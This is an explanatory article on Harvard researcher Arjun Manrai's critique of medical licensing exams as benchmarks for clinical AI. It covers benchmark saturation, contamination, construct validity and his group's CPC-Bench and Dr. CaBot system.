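# Arjun Manrai's critique of medical licensing exams as benchmarks for clinical AI

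## What does Manrai say about licensing exams as tests of medical AI?

Arjun Manrai, who studies medical artificial intelligence at Harvard Medical School, and his co-authors argue that multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams are a poor measure of how an AI system would perform in patient care. They accept that the systems score very well on such questions, and they rate the systems highly on other grounds, but they object to inferring clinical skill from a high score.

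Manrai is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics, the field that applies computing and statistics to medical data. According to Harvard Medical School's *Arjun (Raj) Manrai, PhD*, he leads a lab that uses machine learning and statistical modelling to improve medical decisions, on subjects ranging from AI in diagnosis to genomic data and blood tests. Some of that work examines standards doctors already use, such as a study with colleagues of how new heart-risk equations would change who qualifies for statins. He was a founding deputy editor of *NEJM AI*, a journal on medical AI from the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and is now its senior deputy editor. He also hosts its podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, with Andrew Beam. His editorial role is relevant here because the journal has published several arguments about exams and AI, and only some of them are his.

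### The exam, the question set and the headlines of 2023

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. Step 1 covers the basic science behind medicine, Step 2 covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 covers managing patients without supervision. Most of it is multiple choice. A typical question opens with a clinical vignette, a short written case in which someone has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. The candidate might read about a 32-year-old woman with weight loss, a tremor and a fast pulse, see her thyroid results, and choose the most likely diagnosis from a short list.

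Writing such questions is slow and costly, and the organisations behind the USMLE keep the live ones secret, so AI researchers mostly use a substitute. MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE, has become a standard benchmark for medical AI, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Anyone can download it, draw a sample and score a model. Because the questions and answers are public, they may also be in a model's training data. The model can then score well because it was trained on the same questions, a problem researchers call data contamination. A report that an AI system "passed the USMLE" nearly always means that it reached the passing mark on MedQA, official sample questions or a similar set, not that it took the secure exam.

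ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, researchers published a paper on its performance on questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), and the result was reported as a pass. Lubell, in *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, covered it for the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, as a matter for medical schools to consider. Two months after the paper, Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane published a book on GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Kohane has also written with Manrai. In a passage that Lee reads aloud in Microsoft's *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI*, they say GPT-4 scored above 90 percent on licensing questions, but ask whether that should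 make anyone comfortable using it. They point out that medical trainees need good evaluations in the clinic as well as exam passes. Manrai and his colleagues later pressed the same doubt about exam scores.

The scores kept rising. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* traces the climb:

| System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 1,300 in the style of Step 1 | 86% |
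| GPT-4 Omni | Step 3 | 90.5% |
| SCAI, a clinical tool from the University at Buffalo | Step 3 | 95.1% |
| ChatGPT-5, as scored by the company OpenEvidence | USMLE | 97% |
| OpenEvidence's own system | USMLE | 100% |

The rows come from different question sets and testers, so they do not form a strict ranking. They do illustrate benchmark saturation, which occurs when leading systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The difference between 97 and 100 percent is three questions in every hundred, and a few badly worded questions could account for it.

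### Manrai's record, from December 2024

The earliest item is a preprint, a paper posted before a journal accepts it. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. *Science* later published the study. Manrai is one of its 18 authors, one of three co-senior authors and one of two corresponding authors.

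The abstract criticizes multiple-choice benchmarks as "highly constrained", saturated with impressive LLM results, and having "an unclear relationship to performance in real clinical scenarios". The first criticism concerns the format, since a question with a handful of options leaves out most of what a doctor does. The second is a fact about current scores, and a harder set of multiple-choice questions would fix it, at least for a while. The third is the most important, and it is cautious, because it leaves open the possibility that exam scores are related to patient care.

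In the introduction, Brodeur and colleagues cite a growing literature suggesting that models partly exploit the way questions are phrased and so become "good test takers". They contrast this with clinical practice, where doctors revise diagnoses as new data arrive from several sources and must choose treatments under uncertainty. In the discussion, they state outright that multiple-choice benchmarks "are not realistic proxies for high-stakes medical reasoning". The abstract only expresses doubt, so it helps to specify which of the two sentences is meant when quoting the paper against exams.

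One of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments used clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), difficult real cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with an expert's reasoning and the final diagnosis. They warn that these cases too are becoming saturated, and that the model worked from highly curated information. Because o1-preview may have seen published cases in training, they also checked for contamination by comparing its results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. Two of the faults they find in multiple-choice benchmarks, saturation and distance from real care, are therefore also present, in a milder form, in the harder test they prefer.

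Two easily confused editorials followed in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer, argues that the field should stop relying on exams altogether. Manrai is not an author. Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, gave her reasons in the Science News interview *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* She argued that people based their hopes for these systems on exam results, and that those hopes are now leading to deployments on real patients. She and her colleagues want evaluations built on complex and varied clinical tasks instead.

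Manrai co-wrote the other editorial, *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*, with Adam Rodman, Laura Zwaan and Andrew Olson. They focus on what a good test should contain, above all a human baseline (physicians' scores on the same task), and make four recommendations for building such a test.

Manrai's position overlaps a good deal with that of Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer, who call for dropping exam benchmarks, but his co-authored work does not go that far. In the 2024 preprint, he and his co-authors call for both creating new, more realistic evaluations and enriching existing benchmarks. As an editor, Manrai judged the case for dropping the exams worth printing, but that does not mean he agrees with it.

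Manrai has discussed the question with people close to it on his podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, but the published summaries of three 2025 episodes give his guests' opinions and are no evidence of his own. *From Clinical Notes to GPT-4* (2025), the February episode with Alsentzer, lists the difficulty of evaluating AI in clinical settings among its topics. In March, Manrai and Beam spoke to Morgan Cheatham, an investor and future physician, about his work evaluating ChatGPT on the USMLE. Zwaan, a cognitive psychologist and one of Manrai's co-authors on the editorial, discussed diagnostic error and "machine psychology" in November.

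The best source for words that are Manrai's alone is *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis* (Manrai, 2025), a lecture he gave to doctors at Lowell General Hospital on December 17, 2025. He worked through a case of low blood sugar in which the likely answer was an insulinoma, a tumour that produces insulin. Besides naming the tumour, the case discussion sorts the possible causes into systemic illness, drugs or toxins, and insulin made by the body itself, and it proposes a supervised fast with specific blood measurements to determine the cause. Manrai commented that the final diagnosis "is only part of the story", and that a test which scores nothing else misses many of the skills involved in clinical reasoning.

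Later in the lecture he showed a chart from a 2023 paper by Singhal and colleagues, labeled "AI tested on USMLE questions", with a line marking the passing score. He presented it as one of the signs of the field's progress. He described the results as a whole as "incredible progress", but wrote that "both AI and our evaluations of AI are limited". He did not single out the exam as the weak evaluation in the slide text, though it would be fair to infer from what he had signed a year earlier that he had exams in mind among other tests.

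The most direct statement about exams comes from a paper on Dr. CaBot, an AI system that Manrai's group built to argue through difficult cases as an expert would. In the revised version of *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, which adds results with the newer model GPT-5.4, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) write that most studies of diagnostic reasoning in AI have scored either the final diagnosis on clinical vignettes or multiple-choice answers on standardised exams. They say this "has rightly attracted criticism" because real diagnosis involves communication, conflicting information and uncertainty. Manrai is the last author and the only corresponding author, which in biomedical papers usually marks the person who led the work.

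The word "rightly" commits him to the criticism more plainly than anything in the lecture. But the sentence covers vignettes as well as exams, so it applies to much of the research on AI diagnosis, including studies that never used a licensing question. Read with the lecture, it suggests that Manrai is troubled by any test that rewards only the correct final answer to a case someone else has tidied up. Licensing questions are the best-known example.

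Manrai has said in his own name that current evaluations of AI are limited and that accuracy on the final diagnosis misses much of clinical reasoning. The specific criticisms of multiple-choice benchmarks (that they are constrained, saturated, of uncertain relevance and not a realistic proxy) come from papers with many authors. He is accountable for those papers as a senior author, but nobody outside the group can tell who drafted which line.

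Despite these criticisms, Manrai is not a sceptic about medical AI. The preprint that dismisses multiple-choice benchmarks has "superhuman" in its title and concludes that o1-preview outperformed physicians on several kinds of reasoning task. Buckley and colleagues suggest that systems like theirs could offer quick and useful second opinions on patients with undiagnosed illnesses. On the podcast in November 2024, Manrai and Beam interviewed Courtney Hofmann, whose use of ChatGPT led to her son's diagnosis of tethered cord syndrome, a spinal condition that 17 doctors had missed over three years. In his lecture at Lowell, Manrai asked whether the medicine of 2025 would have seemed like science fiction in 2022. He also listed open problems, including whether anyone yet has "clinical-grade evidence" that AI works, which exam scores were not designed to provide.

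## Why might a near-perfect exam score say little about clinical skill?

A test score is informative only to the extent that it reflects something beyond the test. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits such as intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply it to medical AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They argue that MedQA is only a measuring instrument, and that inferring medical knowledge from a model's high score needs separate evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, raises the same concern about LLM benchmarks in general, that a high score "may be irrelevant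 or even misleading" when construct validity is low.

Some of that evidence exists for human candidates. For example, researchers have compared doctors' USMLE scores with their later professional success. Alaa and his co-authors see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for an LLM. A student who passes has usually also spent years around patients and so tends to have skills that the exam never tests, which a model with the same score may lack.

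A near-perfect exam score may be a poor measure of clinical skill if the leading scores are too close together to tell the models apart, if the model has already seen the answers, or if the questions leave out much of what makes patient care difficult. Manrai and his co-authors have raised each of these concerns about at least one test.

### Scores at the ceiling

Vals AI, an outside testing company, last updated its *MedQA* leaderboard on April 16, 2026. OpenAI's o1 was first with 96.52 percent, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37. The company has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

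The number of questions determines whether gaps of this size are meaningful. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). MedQA's standard test set has 1,273 questions, so the margin at 96.4 percent correct is about 1.0 point either way. Vals AI used a random sample of 2,000 questions, which lowers the margin to about 0.8 points. The top three models are within 0.15 points of one another, or about three questions.

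Every model answers the same questions, so a fairer comparison of two models counts only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Two models at 96.4 percent each miss about 72 of the 2,000. If half of each model's misses are shared, the models differ on 72 questions, and one would need to lead by about 17 questions, or 0.8 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Eleven models on the leaderboard are within 0.71 points of the top. Newer models do not always rank higher, either. o1, released in December 2024, ranks above GPT 5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks below its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

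Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100 percent on MedQA. On the standard test set, a model at 96.4 percent misses about 46 questions and a perfect one misses none, a difference that sampling noise would not explain. The value of those extra 46 answers is less clear, because a perfect score requires agreeing with any errors in the answer key.

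Saturation makes MedQA useless for choosing between the best systems, but it doesn't show that their scores are undeserved. The same leaderboard lists GPT 3.5 at 58.5 percent and GPT-4 Turbo at 82.0, so the benchmark did separate models while there was room to improve. A test that every leading system passes can also still be a sensible minimum requirement.

### Answers in the training data

A near-perfect score could reflect contamination, meaning that the exam questions were in the model's training data. An LLM learns by predicting text, so it can reproduce an answer it has seen often enough without working through the case. The effect may be partial, for instance when the model has seen a paraphrase of the question or a student's notes on it.

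MedQA is badly exposed to this problem because it has been public since 2020 and most of it was meant for training. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) report in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* that the US questions are split into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for validation and 1,273 for testing. A random draw of 2,000, like the one Vals AI made, must include at least 727 questions from outside the test set, and on average about 1,600 would come from the training portion. A developer that trained on that portion in good faith would still have raised its model's score on the leaderboard.

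In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the *Science* version of the study that Manrai co-led, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) checked for contamination by comparing o1-preview's results on CPCs from before and after its training data ended in October 2023. The 143 cases dated from 2021 to September 2024. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list for 79.8 percent of the earlier cases and 73.5 percent of the later ones. They found no evidence of a significant difference (P = 0.59).

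That result offers only limited reassurance. The percentages are consistent with 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones. These counts match the study's overall rate of 78.3 percent, and a chi-squared test with continuity correction on them also gives P = 0.59. The model scored 6.3 points higher on the cases it might have seen, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from about −10 to +23 points. The data are compatible with no memorisation, but also with memorisation raising the score by 20 points.

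With only 34 later cases, the check had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was around 23 points. Detecting a 6-point difference as reliably would take roughly 670 cases on each side of the cutoff. The journal published about 38 suitable cases a year over the study period, so collecting enough new ones at that rate would take more than 17 years. Differences in difficulty between older and newer cases could also hide an effect or mimic one. The lower figure, from the later cases, is perhaps the more useful result because o1-preview could not have memorised their published answers. It still listed the right diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of them.

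Buckley, Conci and colleagues ran a similar check in the Dr. CaBot paper, *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, first posted in 2025. They compared every model's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff, found similar performance on the newer cases, and concluded that this reduced concerns about leakage. The sample of newer cases is again likely to be small. Their main set has 377 cases from January 2015 to February 2025, about three a month, and the training data of o3, the OpenAI model behind Dr. CaBot, ended in May 2024. That leaves probably fewer than 30 cases that o3 could not have seen. For the blinded comparison between Dr. CaBot and human experts, they used cases from 2023 onwards to reduce the risk of memorisation, but the first 17 months of that period fall before o3's cutoff.

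Unreleased cases avoid the problem of dates. Brodeur and his co-authors also gave o1-preview six vignettes from a landmark study of computer diagnosis. To prevent memorisation, the study's custodians have never released them, so the model could hardly have recalled the answers. Its median score was 97 percent, against 92 for GPT-4 and 74 for physicians using conventional resources. Six cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the interval around the model's estimated 20.2-point lead over those physicians ran from −0.4 to 40.9.

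These checks all used diagnostic cases, so they don't rule out contamination in MedQA, whose questions and answers have been online for years. Griot and his co-authors cite an experiment closer to the exam format, in which researchers swapped brand and generic drug names in biomedical benchmarks. Scores fell by up to 10 percent, even though the swap didn't change the medical content. The models may depend on familiar wording, or they may just be worse at recognizing some drug names. Contamination probably inflates MedQA scores somewhat, but none of these results gives a reliable estimate of how much.

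### From exam questions to patients

Even new, secret licensing questions would present tidied facts and a short list of answers that includes the right one. In the *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that several of their tests, which rely on curated cases and questions written for teaching, may overstate how well AI would perform on the "messy" data of ordinary clinical work.

Shreya Johri and colleagues studied this problem with CRAFT-MD (2025), a framework that turns exam-style vignettes into simulated conversations. The model has to get the facts by questioning a simulated patient, rather than receiving the whole case at once. Alaa and colleagues explain that this tests skills that question-answering benchmarks miss, such as taking a thorough history and asking open-ended questions. Griot and his co-authors cite CRAFT-MD among the realistic evaluations in which LLMs do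 poorly compared with medical experts. Johri's team tested models of the GPT-4 generation, so the result may not hold for current systems.

The answer options may also help a model. To test how well models could score through test-taking skill alone, Griot and colleagues wrote an exam about a fictional organ, the "Glianorex". A physician outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the outline into textbooks and 488 four-option questions in English, with French translations. The tested models averaged 63.8 percent without ever seeing the textbooks. Two physicians who tried a sample of 100 questions each scored 27 percent, about what guessing would produce.

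In a follow-up, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options, without the questions. It still chose correctly 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent when given the full question. Its written reasoning included exam tactics, such as preferring the most specific option when the others were generic.

The main comparison covered models that are old by current standards: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two small medical models and open models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen1.5 and Yi families. LLMs also wrote the questions, so the wrong options may contain stylistic clues that other LLMs can easily detect. Griot and his co-authors repeated the work with two question-writing models and shuffled the answers, but they accept that some bias may remain. It is not known whether real licensing questions contain as many clues.

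Suppose they do, and that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the rest right through test-taking skill. Its score is then k + (1 − k)g. If g is 64 percent, a score of 96.4 percent implies that the model knows about 90 percent of the answers. If the model guessed blindly, g would be 25 percent and the same score would imply that it knows about 95 percent. Test-taking skill therefore explains little of a near-perfect score. It could explain far more of the early results. GPT 3.5 scored 58.5 percent on the Vals AI leaderboard, which is lower than the average score on the invented organ. The objection was strongest against the "passes" of 2023 and has weakened as scores have risen.

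Answering an exam question is different from applying the same knowledge to a patient's record. To test how the two are connected, Alaa and his co-authors matched each MedQA question to 10 progress notes from a large academic hospital. In each note, the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions and the hospital cases. GPT-4 scored 71 percent on MedQA and 28 percent on the hospital cases, while Llama 3 scored 54 percent and 48 percent.

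They also calculated how often a model that answered an exam question correctly was also right on the matching hospital cases. If the exam perfectly predicted performance on those cases, the figure would be close to 100 percent. For the seven models they report, it ranged from 29 to 56 percent, only 1 to 14 points above each model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases. This may be partly because real notes contain many more medical concepts than vignettes, most of them irrelevant to the decision.

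The authors present the experiment as a proof of concept, and its limitations justify that caution. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge. Matching by drug or diagnosis is crude, since two patients with the same disease can have quite different problems. The models are also old. One of the authors, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, co-wrote the editorial calling for an end to exam benchmarks. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between MedQA and hospital accuracy is about zero, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.7.

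BRIDGE is a much larger and more recent test. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* describes it as a measure of how well LLMs understand patient care text in nine languages. Its 87 tasks range from triage to consultation and draw on real clinical sources, including health records and doctor-patient consultations. In a presentation to the American Medical Informatics Association, Jie Yang of Harvard Medical School said the project covered 95 models and over one million samples derived from health records. Several open models matched proprietary ones, and prompting a model to reason step by step often lowered its accuracy.

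According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92 on medical exams but reached only 44.8 percent on BRIDGE's real-world tasks. The results were out by June 2026, so they do not cover the strongest models released since. The two scores are not on a common scale, because the exam score is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, while the BRIDGE score combines many kinds of task in several languages. Judging whether 44.8 percent is poor would require clinicians' scores on the same tasks, the human baseline that Manrai and his co-authors ask for. BRIDGE does establish that a model can get near-perfect exam scores and still have a lot of room to improve at reading clinical text.

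### How well do exam scores predict other results?

The most substantial evidence in favour of exam scores comes from Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*. They gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 LLMs from 168 published studies and asked whether models with higher benchmark scores also did better in those evaluations. For MedQA the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.59. That was the highest figure for any benchmark they examined, medical or general. It varied a good deal with the kind of work:

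| Clinical task | Tasks analysed | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.59 suggests that exam scores have some meaning, but many of the "clinical" evaluations closely resemble exams. Quizzes and board examinations made up 39 percent of them, clinical vignettes made up another 39 percent, and two-thirds used multiple-choice questions. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with results from board examinations and 0.54 with results from vignettes, so some of the agreement is between one exam and another. However, the 0.59 figure may be too low, because each task compared fewer than four models on average and noisy rankings tend to weaken a correlation. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about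 42 percent of the medical benchmark scores from the rest of their data.

Their sample runs from small open models to GPT-4o and contains no reasoning models, the type that now leads MedQA. Over such a wide range, a better exam score usually indicates a more capable model. Score differences are much less informative among systems that all score about 96 percent. If scores within a group are spread a tenth as widely as in the full sample, the standard correction for restricted range reduces a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.07. The top eleven models on the Vals AI leaderboard are even closer together, spanning 0.7 points, while the full list spans more than 50 points.

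Exam scores can therefore help separate weak models from strong ones. A model that scores 60 percent on MedQA is very likely to be worse at diagnosis than one that scores 95 percent, and a developer could reasonably reject it on that basis. But scores indicate little about which of two leading systems is better, and not much more about skill at tasks such as extracting information from records, where even the wide sample showed only a weak link. A correlation between rankings also can't show whether the best model is good enough to use on patients, because it may still make too many mistakes.

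Alaa and his co-authors argue that researchers should validate benchmarks before using them to evaluate models. Hospitals could test models on both a public benchmark and their own records, then publish only how well the benchmark predicted performance on those records, without sharing patient data. Researchers could then rank all benchmarks, including licensing-style tests, by how many hospitals had validated them.

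## What tests does he propose instead, and how do they work?

Manrai and his colleagues want tests that use difficult real cases and score the steps of a diagnosis as well as its conclusion. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* editorial, Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai argue that physicians should extensively validate new benchmarks, including simulations in which one AI agent plays the patient and another plays the doctor.

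Researchers can run such a simulation thousands of times at little cost, but a simulated patient may be more orderly than a real one, and nobody will notice unless people read the conversations. *VeriSim* (2026), a framework that makes simulated patients communicate less clearly, gives an idea of the work involved. Its developers collected human ratings of 300 conversations. The two evaluators' scores for clinical usefulness had a correlation of 0.80 with each other and 0.74 with an AI judge's scores. The evaluators also rated the conversations highly.

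### A century of difficult cases

For their own benchmark, Manrai's group used the CPCs, the published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. According to Caruso in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, doctors there began teaching from patients' case histories in the late 1800s. In 1900 Richard Cabot, a physician at the hospital, made the exercise part of the curriculum at Harvard Medical School. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published the cases since 1923, when it had a different name.

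Each CPC begins with the patient's history, examination and early test results. An expert who usually took no part in the patient's care then explains to colleagues which conditions could account for the findings and which is most likely. Afterwards, the patient's own doctors reveal the final diagnosis and how they reached it. Manrai told Caruso that the cases are "filled with distractions and red herrings". Unlike a licensing exam question, a CPC has no list of answers to choose from.

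Computer scientists have long seen the cases as a challenge. The New Yorker article *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors* describes INTERNIST-1, a 1970s program based on conversations with the physician Jack Myers, who used CPCs to show how he reasoned. The program did as well as some doctors on a variety of cases, but someone had to enter the details by hand, and one analysis could take more than an hour.

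### How CPC-Bench works

Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench from 7,102 CPCs published between 1923 and 2025, plus 1,021 of the journal's Image Challenges, which are multiple-choice picture quizzes. Ten physicians, half of them still in training, annotated 20 case reports each. They divided each patient's story into events, such as a period of illness at home or a hospital admission, and labelled the diseases, tests and treatments in the text. They also recorded whether each test result was abnormal or explicitly normal.

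Two physicians annotated each of about 100 case reports. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check an automated method based on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and then applied the method to the whole collection.

The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In the three largest sets of CPC questions, models answer only a portion held out for scoring.

| Task | What the model must do | Scored on | Marking |
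|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | List ten possible diagnoses from the case text | 377 cases | AI grader |
| Testing plan | Propose the next test or treatment | 377 cases | AI grader |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | Update the list as events arrive | 377 cases | AI grader |
| Information omission | List diagnoses with normal findings removed | 377 cases | AI grader |
| Clinical reasoning | Give evidence for and against each diagnosis | 377 cases | AI grader |
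| Literature search | Find the source for a clinical claim | 659 claims | AI grader |
| Question answering | Answer multiple-choice questions about a case | 1,869 questions | Exact match |
| Visual question answering | Answer multiple-choice questions about a figure | 1,919 questions | Exact match |
| Visual differential diagnosis | Diagnose from images and tables alone | 356 cases | AI grader |
| Image Challenge | Answer a multiple-choice picture quiz | 1,021 questions | Exact match |

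Although the collection spans a century, none of the scored tasks uses a CPC from before 1980.

The touchpoints task is the furthest from an exam question. The model first sees only the earliest event in the case and lists ten possible diagnoses. It then receives the next event and revises the list, for up to five rounds. In the first version of the paper, o3 had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27 percent of cases after one event, and the older GPT-4o had it in 24 percent. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 29 percentage points (95 percent interval 22 to 36) and GPT-4o had gained 15. The two models were almost level after the first event, so most of o3's advantage came from making better use of later information, which a single score on the full case would not show. The task still leaves out part of the doctor's job, because the model receives the next facts regardless of its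 answers and never has to decide what to ask.

The omission task measures how much a model benefits from work the patient's doctors have already done. A report that a patient has no swollen lymph nodes means someone thought to check for them. When the researchers removed such normal findings, models ranked the right diagnosis first less often, by 4 to 5 percentage points on average.

Scores on the other tasks varied widely. In the first version, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of cases and in its top ten in 84 percent. It chose an appropriate next test in 98 percent and answered 88 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the case text correctly. Images were harder, with both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 72 percent on the multiple-choice questions about figures. Given only a case's images and tables, o3 put the right diagnosis first 19 percent of the time.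 In the literature search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 49 percent and o3 scored 32 percent, but both had to recall the references from memory. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, rose from 25 to 47 percent when it could search a database.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The contrast between the text and image results still shows where the benchmark had room to measure progress.

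### Dr. CaBot and the written argument

The expert in a CPC builds a case for a diagnosis and presents it to colleagues, which the ten tasks do not fully cover. Manrai and Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student in his lab, designed an AI system called Dr. CaBot to attempt this. Dr. CaBot is not a test, but it produces a complete argument for physicians to judge.

Given a new case, CaBot finds the two most similar ones among more than 6,000 earlier CPCs and gives its underlying model, o3, the experts' write-ups as a guide to style. The model can then search about 1.6 million abstracts from leading clinical journals up to 25 times before it writes its differential diagnosis. For the video version, o3 also writes slides and a script, which a synthetic voice reads. The researchers told o3 to include "uh" and "um" in the script.

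Buckley and colleagues evaluated the written version by giving five physicians pairs of texts on the same case, one by CaBot and one by the expert in the journal, without saying which was which. The physicians misjudged the source in 46 of 62 trials. They also rated CaBot's texts higher on overall quality, justification, citations and reader engagement.

Guessing would have produced about 31 errors, so the physicians could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart but were usually wrong about who wrote which. The sample is effectively smaller than 62 trials, because they come from 31 paired readings and calling one text the AI's normally makes the other the expert's. Counting each pair once widens the 95 percent interval for correct answers from 17–38 percent to roughly 14–43 percent, which is still below half. The result is good evidence that CaBot can imitate an expert's writing, as its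 designers had instructed it to do, but weaker evidence of its medical ability, because a persuasive argument can end in the wrong diagnosis.

CaBot also competed publicly against Daniel Restrepo, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital and a co-author of the CaBot paper, at a Harvard event in July 2025. Both diagnosed Löfgren syndrome, a rare form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis. Restrepo had prepared for six weeks and CaBot for six minutes, according to *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors*. Rodman pointed out that Restrepo had reasoned from the combination of symptoms, while CaBot had started from the pattern of nodules on a lung scan.

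That October, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published CaBot's discussion of a 36-year-old man with sepsis beside one by the diagnostician Gurpreet Dhaliwal. Neither had seen the other's reasoning, and the editors printed CaBot's text verbatim, errors included, according to *NEJM Clinician*. Nobody had analysed the text for correctness, according to an editor's note quoted by Caruso. Dhaliwal and CaBot reached comparable diagnoses, but two cases are too few to show how often CaBot would match an expert.

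The revised paper adds a harder trial, on patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose. CaBot, using the newer GPT-5.4, read summary letters about 72 patients. It named the correct category of disease in 50 cases and the specific disease or gene in 46. Genetic counsellors marked the answers by hand.

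Many of the reference answers were provisional because the network had evaluated and diagnosed only 26 of the patients. For the other 46, the counsellors compared CaBot's answer with a diagnosis that the network had suggested from the medical records alone. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 33 of those 46 cases, but in only 13 of the 26 that the network had evaluated. It may have agreed more often with the provisional answers because both came from reading records. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. When the letter did not, CaBot named the right category in 10 of 26 cases.

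### How much of CPC-Bench is an exam?

Much of CPC-Bench is multiple choice, a format that Manrai and his co-authors have criticised. Three of its ten tasks use this format, and they contain 39,407 of the 47,648 questions, or 83 percent. Among the items used for scoring, the share is about 62 percent.

Buckley and colleagues combine the tasks with a micro-average, which gives every item the same weight, so tasks with more items have a larger effect on the overall scores. If each case in the touchpoints task counts once, multiple-choice questions make up about 42 percent of the pooled text score and 89 percent of the pooled image score. The differential diagnosis task makes up less than 9 percent of the text score. A model that improved by 10 points at multiple choice would therefore gain about 4.2 points on the pooled text score, compared with about 0.9 points for the same improvement at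 listing diagnoses.

Weighting the tasks equally in the average would largely solve this problem for text. The researchers also report results for each task, which are much more informative. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest model on the multiple-choice text questions, answered 66 percent of them correctly, which leaves little room to separate good models from mediocre ones on that task.

The researchers also used o4-mini to write most of the multiple-choice questions from the case text and captions. Two physicians each checked 50 text questions and 50 image questions, and they found one invalid question in each set and two trivial ones among the image questions. One invalid question in a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate as high as 10.6 percent, which would mean nearly 2,000 faulty text questions. Since o3 missed only 12 percent of the text questions it attempted, faulty questions could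 account for many of its apparent mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends that benchmarks made with AI help be continually updated, with clear version histories and experts checking the parts where their judgement matters most, and CPC-Bench would benefit from the same approach.

### An AI grader for free-text answers

Free-text answers avoid the problem of visible options, but they have to be marked. For tasks that ask for a list of diagnoses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether the list includes the correct one. The researchers compared its results with physicians' marks on 1,467 lists from earlier studies and found 86 percent agreement. For testing plans, agreement was 84 percent, based on only 112 physician scores.

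The health care executive Rollwage (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in health care*, objects that using AI to grade medical AI is circular. The comparison with physicians partly addresses this objection, because it checks the grader against human judgement. It would be more convincing with a figure for how often two physicians agree on the same lists, as in *VeriSim*. If physicians also disagree with each other on one list in seven, the grader is about as good as a human marker.

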